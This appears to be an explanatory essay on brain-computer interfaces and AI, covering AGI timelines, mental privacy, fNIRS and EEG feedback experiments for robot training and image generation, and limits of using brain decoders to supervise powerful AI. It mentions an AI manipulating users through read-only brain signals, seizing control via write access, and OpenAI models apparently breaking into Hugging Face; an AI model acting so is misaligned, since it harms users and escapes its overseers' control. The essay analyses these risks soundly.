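The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg in November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction.

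Part of the difference comes from the milestones, since beating top professionals in every such occupation is a harder test than Legg's minimal version of AGI. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's breakthroughs in mathematics.

If a BCI that improves healthy people's thinking takes ten years to develop, it would arrive in 2036. That would be fast, given that Merge Labs has not announced a human trial, but it would still be seven or eight years after Hassabis expects AGI. It would also be more than a decade before the panel's median dates. The hope that BCIs will help people keep up with AI is therefore plausible only if the slower forecasts are right, though the people who promote it tend to believe the faster ones.

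McCaleb faced the same difficulty in 2023. He estimated that upgrading humans would take about 15 years, but that they would lose control of AI in about six. He concluded that people should speed up BCI research and try to stay in control for longer. One reader, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety, replied that substantial enhancement was more like 50 to 75 years away, and that gaining time would be easier than speeding up the research.

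AI could speed up the development of brain interfaces by doing some of the research. But an AI capable of transforming neuroscience would already be very powerful, so people would have to be able to trust it before they got the interface that was supposed to make it safe.

Shulman sees more promise in uses that don't require anyone to keep pace with AI. Enhancement before AGI could help people make better decisions while they still matter, for example about how to align the first systems. He also imagines American and Chinese leaders using brain readings to prove to each other that they are telling the truth about an AI treaty. That would require a lie detector that a determined head of government couldn't beat, but it would address distrust between rivals, one of the main obstacles to slowing AI down.

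### What a read-only link leaves open

Altman has said that he might want a device that only reads his thoughts. This would avoid the worst danger of a device that can write to the brain, which is that an AI could take over the brain by changing neural activity directly. niplav agrees, and worries only that the AI would learn about human psychology faster.

That worry deserves more weight. A read-only device cannot change what someone thinks, but the AI connected to it can still talk to them. It could try an argument, detect that the user was anxious before they said anything, and switch to another. Social media feeds already do something similar with clicks and scrolling. Brain signals would be much better data, and users could not tell from a "read-only" label how the software used those signals.

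Mental privacy is a separate problem. Jiang notes that a high-bandwidth BCI could detect emotion, fatigue, attention, and words a person considered but decided not to say. He argues that a decoded thought should count as someone's expression only after the person has recognised and approved it. This confirmation takes time, so as a device reads thoughts faster, its overall speed depends more on how quickly the user can confirm them.

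Bashkansky's sketch of life with a thought-reading headband shows how tempting it would be to skip this step. Her imagined device automatically sends her thoughts every ten seconds. While she makes coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and an AI agent starts updating a chart for it. This is harmless and rather charming, but she did not ask for it, and the same setting would also send a thought about quitting her job.

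Ball asks how courts should treat subpoenas and warrants for data about what is happening in someone's mind, and wants stronger legal protection for it. Safeguards such as encryption would keep out thieves, but they would not restrain a company that the user had authorised to read the signals, or an AI system that needed those signals to work.

### Do brain signals reveal what people want?

A brain interface would help with alignment if AI systems went wrong mainly because they misunderstood people. Misunderstanding is sometimes the cause, and an interface might well help a user who finds it hard to explain what she wants. But it was already clear, without a brain interface, that OpenAI did not want its models to break into Hugging Face.

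The channel would also have to distinguish a person's longer-term wishes from momentary ones. Altman's example of social media feeds shows why this is difficult. A brain scan of someone scrolling at midnight might correctly show that she wants one more post, while her wish to be asleep by eleven may be barely active. She might express that wish better by setting a timer in the afternoon, which requires no brain data.

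Some researchers hope to find deeper values in the brain. A proposal in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* would use machine learning to infer "value spaces" from an extremely large set of brain recordings and steer AI models with them. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its ultimate aims separate from its habits and its means of getting things. People also work out what they value by thinking and arguing about it, so for many questions the brain may not yet contain an answer.

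The experiments so far have been much more modest. Many of them use error-related potentials, brief electrical signals that the brain produces when someone notices a mistake. An electrode cap can detect these signals while a person watches a robot, and the robot can use them as negative feedback.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) measured blood flow instead. Its 25 participants wore a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain. They watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When they only watched, the software was programmed to make some bad moves. A model then estimated from the brain data how well the task was going. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 67% when it chose between good and bad performance and 46% when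 it chose among three levels. Calibrating the model with a little data from each new person improved its scores.

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. The robot learned faster when the brain signal adjusted its estimates of how good each action was, but adding the signal to its reward made almost no difference. When the team deliberately corrupted the signal, the improvement shrank, which is good evidence that the brain data had caused it. The signal helped only early in training, until the robot was succeeding in about a fifth of its attempts.

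This is a real result about training robots, but it provides little evidence about human values. The robot got better at moving a cube without learning anything about what a particular person wanted, because the labels for good and bad moves came from software that could already do the task. Santaniello and colleagues assumed that the participants would have judged the moves the same way, but they acknowledge that this may not be true.

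Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, came closer to measuring preferences. Ten healthy people wore a 64-channel scalp cap while looking at AI-generated images, and pressed a button to say whether each one satisfied them. The best decoder predicted their answers from brain activity before the button press with about 81% accuracy. The team then built a loop:

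1. An AI model generates an image from a written prompt.
2. The decoder estimates whether the viewer is satisfied.
3. If not, a language model rewrites the prompt and the image model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied viewers rose from 65% to 92%. But the main comparison is with the model's first attempt, so some of the improvement probably came from having more attempts and better prompts, which would have helped without a brain signal. The decoder also detects only whether the viewer is unhappy, not why. Most people could report that more accurately by pressing a button, though even a crude signal could be very useful to someone who cannot press one.

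An accuracy of 81% would be far too low for supervising powerful AI. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a decoder correctly reads the supervisor's reaction 80% of the time. The decoder would raise about 200 false alarms for every 1,000 actions and still miss a fifth of the harmful ones. Even a perfect decoder would miss any harm that the supervisor failed to notice, which is the main difficulty in supervising systems more capable than people.

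Better sensors and more data will probably improve these results. The podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* presents brain signals as a way for AI to understand what people "truly value". It features Thorsten Zander, who coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for devices that read a user's mental state without deliberate commands. Zander co-founded a company in this field, so he has a stake in its success. The experiments with robots and images detected people's reactions to what was in front of them, which is useful feedback but much less than an understanding of what they truly value.

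### Making AI meaningful

Blania's argument avoids most of these objections because it does not promise safety. If AI systems come to do most discovery and invention, people may be well looked after and still feel like spectators. A device that helped people understand the discoveries, or take part in making them, would be worth having even if it never let people keep up with the AI systems.

A brain interface can be valuable without making anyone more productive, because people care about experiencing and doing things as well as getting results. Angle illustrates this with an imaginary carnival game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog, and the player throws a basketball into the left or right hoop to match. The decision is only one bit, and a robot could take the shot, but the player would then miss the fun of watching the screen, aiming and throwing.

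Blania also wants BCIs to help people imagine and understand more, but none has yet done either for a healthy person. Jiang thinks that stimulating the brain may speed up learning but doubts that a device could install a skill. A pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and past experience. He leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge to the brain.

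Altman made a similar promise about AI in general in a May 2026 tweet about building tools to "augment and elevate people". Torres took the tweet as an attempt to calm people worried about layoffs, and pointed out that OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The tweet and the definition are compatible in principle, since a system that outperforms people could still work for them. But the same system could help one accountant do the work of ten and leave the other nine without jobs. Giving all ten brain interfaces would save their jobs only if an accountant with an interface did something the AI could not do as well or as cheaply alone.
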